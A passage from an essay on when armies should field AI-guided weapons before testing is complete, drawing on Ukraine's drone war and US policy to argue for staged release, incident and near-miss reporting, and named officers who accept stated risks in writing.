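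Delay also does far more harm in some countries than in others. Ukraine loses people every week. The United States was not fighting for its survival in January 2026, so Hegseth's instruction to weigh risks as though at war assumed a level of harm from delay that his forces were not suffering at the time. His supporters can reply that an army that learns slowly in peacetime will start the next war behind. That is a good reason to run more trials in peacetime, when a failed trial does little harm, but a weaker reason to skip them.

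People also disagree about who may accept the risk. Soldiers in a besieged town may prefer an unproven drone to none, and they have a strong claim to decide if they have been told honestly what it might do. A board in Washington that waives a test accepts the risk on behalf of crews who may never hear about it. Companies also have an interest, though they can learn from a failure without losing any of their own people. The Insider describes Ukraine as Palantir's largest testing ground for military AI. Fedorov said the exchange benefits both sides, since partners train their models on real data and Ukraine gets new systems faster.

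Civilians near the target have no say. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible", and that this will always conflict with international law to some extent. He also called the human in the loop a "nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. If he is right, Ukraine's rule that a person must approve each target protects civilians less than it appears to.

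But Ukraine's civilians also benefit when weapons enter service quickly. Interceptor drones, some with AI guidance, now account for nearly 30% of Ukraine's aerial kills, according to UNITED24 Media. Because Ukraine has closed its airspace to airliners, an interceptor has few civilians to hit in the air, although debris can still kill people on the ground. A ground-attack drone near a working farm poses more risk to civilians, so an army could reasonably hurry the interceptor into service and delay the ground-attack drone.

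### Fielding a weapon before the evidence is complete

Armies can limit a weapon's approval to the uses they have tested. The former intelligence official recommends this for AI models, instead of a blanket declaration that a model is safe for government. A drone might be approved for use against aircraft in March and against vehicles in open country in June, while towns stay off limits. But a desperate unit will use it in a town anyway. Incident reports therefore have to record the place, the task and the software version, so that reviewers can tell whether the weapon failed at an approved task or someone used it beyond its limits. Units will not report unapproved uses honestly if they expect punishment for every breach.

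A force can also release a weapon to one unit before the rest. Ukraine's K-2 Brigade was the first to use an AI-powered anti-drone gun turret in combat, and more than ten units now have it, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. The ministry does not say whether the brigade's results determined the wider release. A staged release limits the damage from a hidden fault. If an attack drone picks the wrong target once in 20 flights, 60 flights by one company will produce about three wrongful attacks, while 600 flights by ten companies will produce about 30.

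Staged release only works if someone decides in advance which results would stop the next stage. Commanders will find it much harder to withdraw a weapon once ten companies have built their tactics around it. The force has to log every flight as well as every incident, because three wrongful attacks are a rate of 5% in 60 flights but 0.05% in 6,000.

Closer monitoring would help at the start. For the first few hundred flights, a team from outside the unit could watch the video of every attack and look for civilian vehicles that the drone hit or nearly hit. An army at war may not have analysts to spare for this. The monitoring also needs reports of near misses, which are the earliest sign of a fault that has not yet killed anyone. Commanders should expect more reports once monitoring begins, because people find more problems when they look for them. If commanders treat the rise as proof that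 the drone has become worse, they will discourage the crews who report most carefully.

An army will sometimes have to use a weapon that it knows it has not tested enough. The fairest way is for a named officer to accept a stated risk in writing, for example no more than one wrongful attack in 200 flights, with flights allowed only over open country and until 1 March. British and American rules already specify who may approve an autonomous weapon. Putting a number on the risk also allows later events to prove the estimate wrong. If the true rate were one in 200, the chance of two or more wrongful attacks in the first 40 flights would be only about 2%, so two would be strong evidence that the risk was much higher than the officer thought.

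For this to work, incident reports have to reach the officer quickly. They should also go to someone who can overrule him, since he has a personal reason to explain away bad results. Civilians have no say in what he signs, so the law of war still limits the risk he may accept on their behalf.

Hegseth's strategy already gives each of its main projects a single accountable leader, who has to show progress to the deputy secretary every month. Requiring those leaders to report incidents and near misses alongside the speed of deployment would delay them very little.
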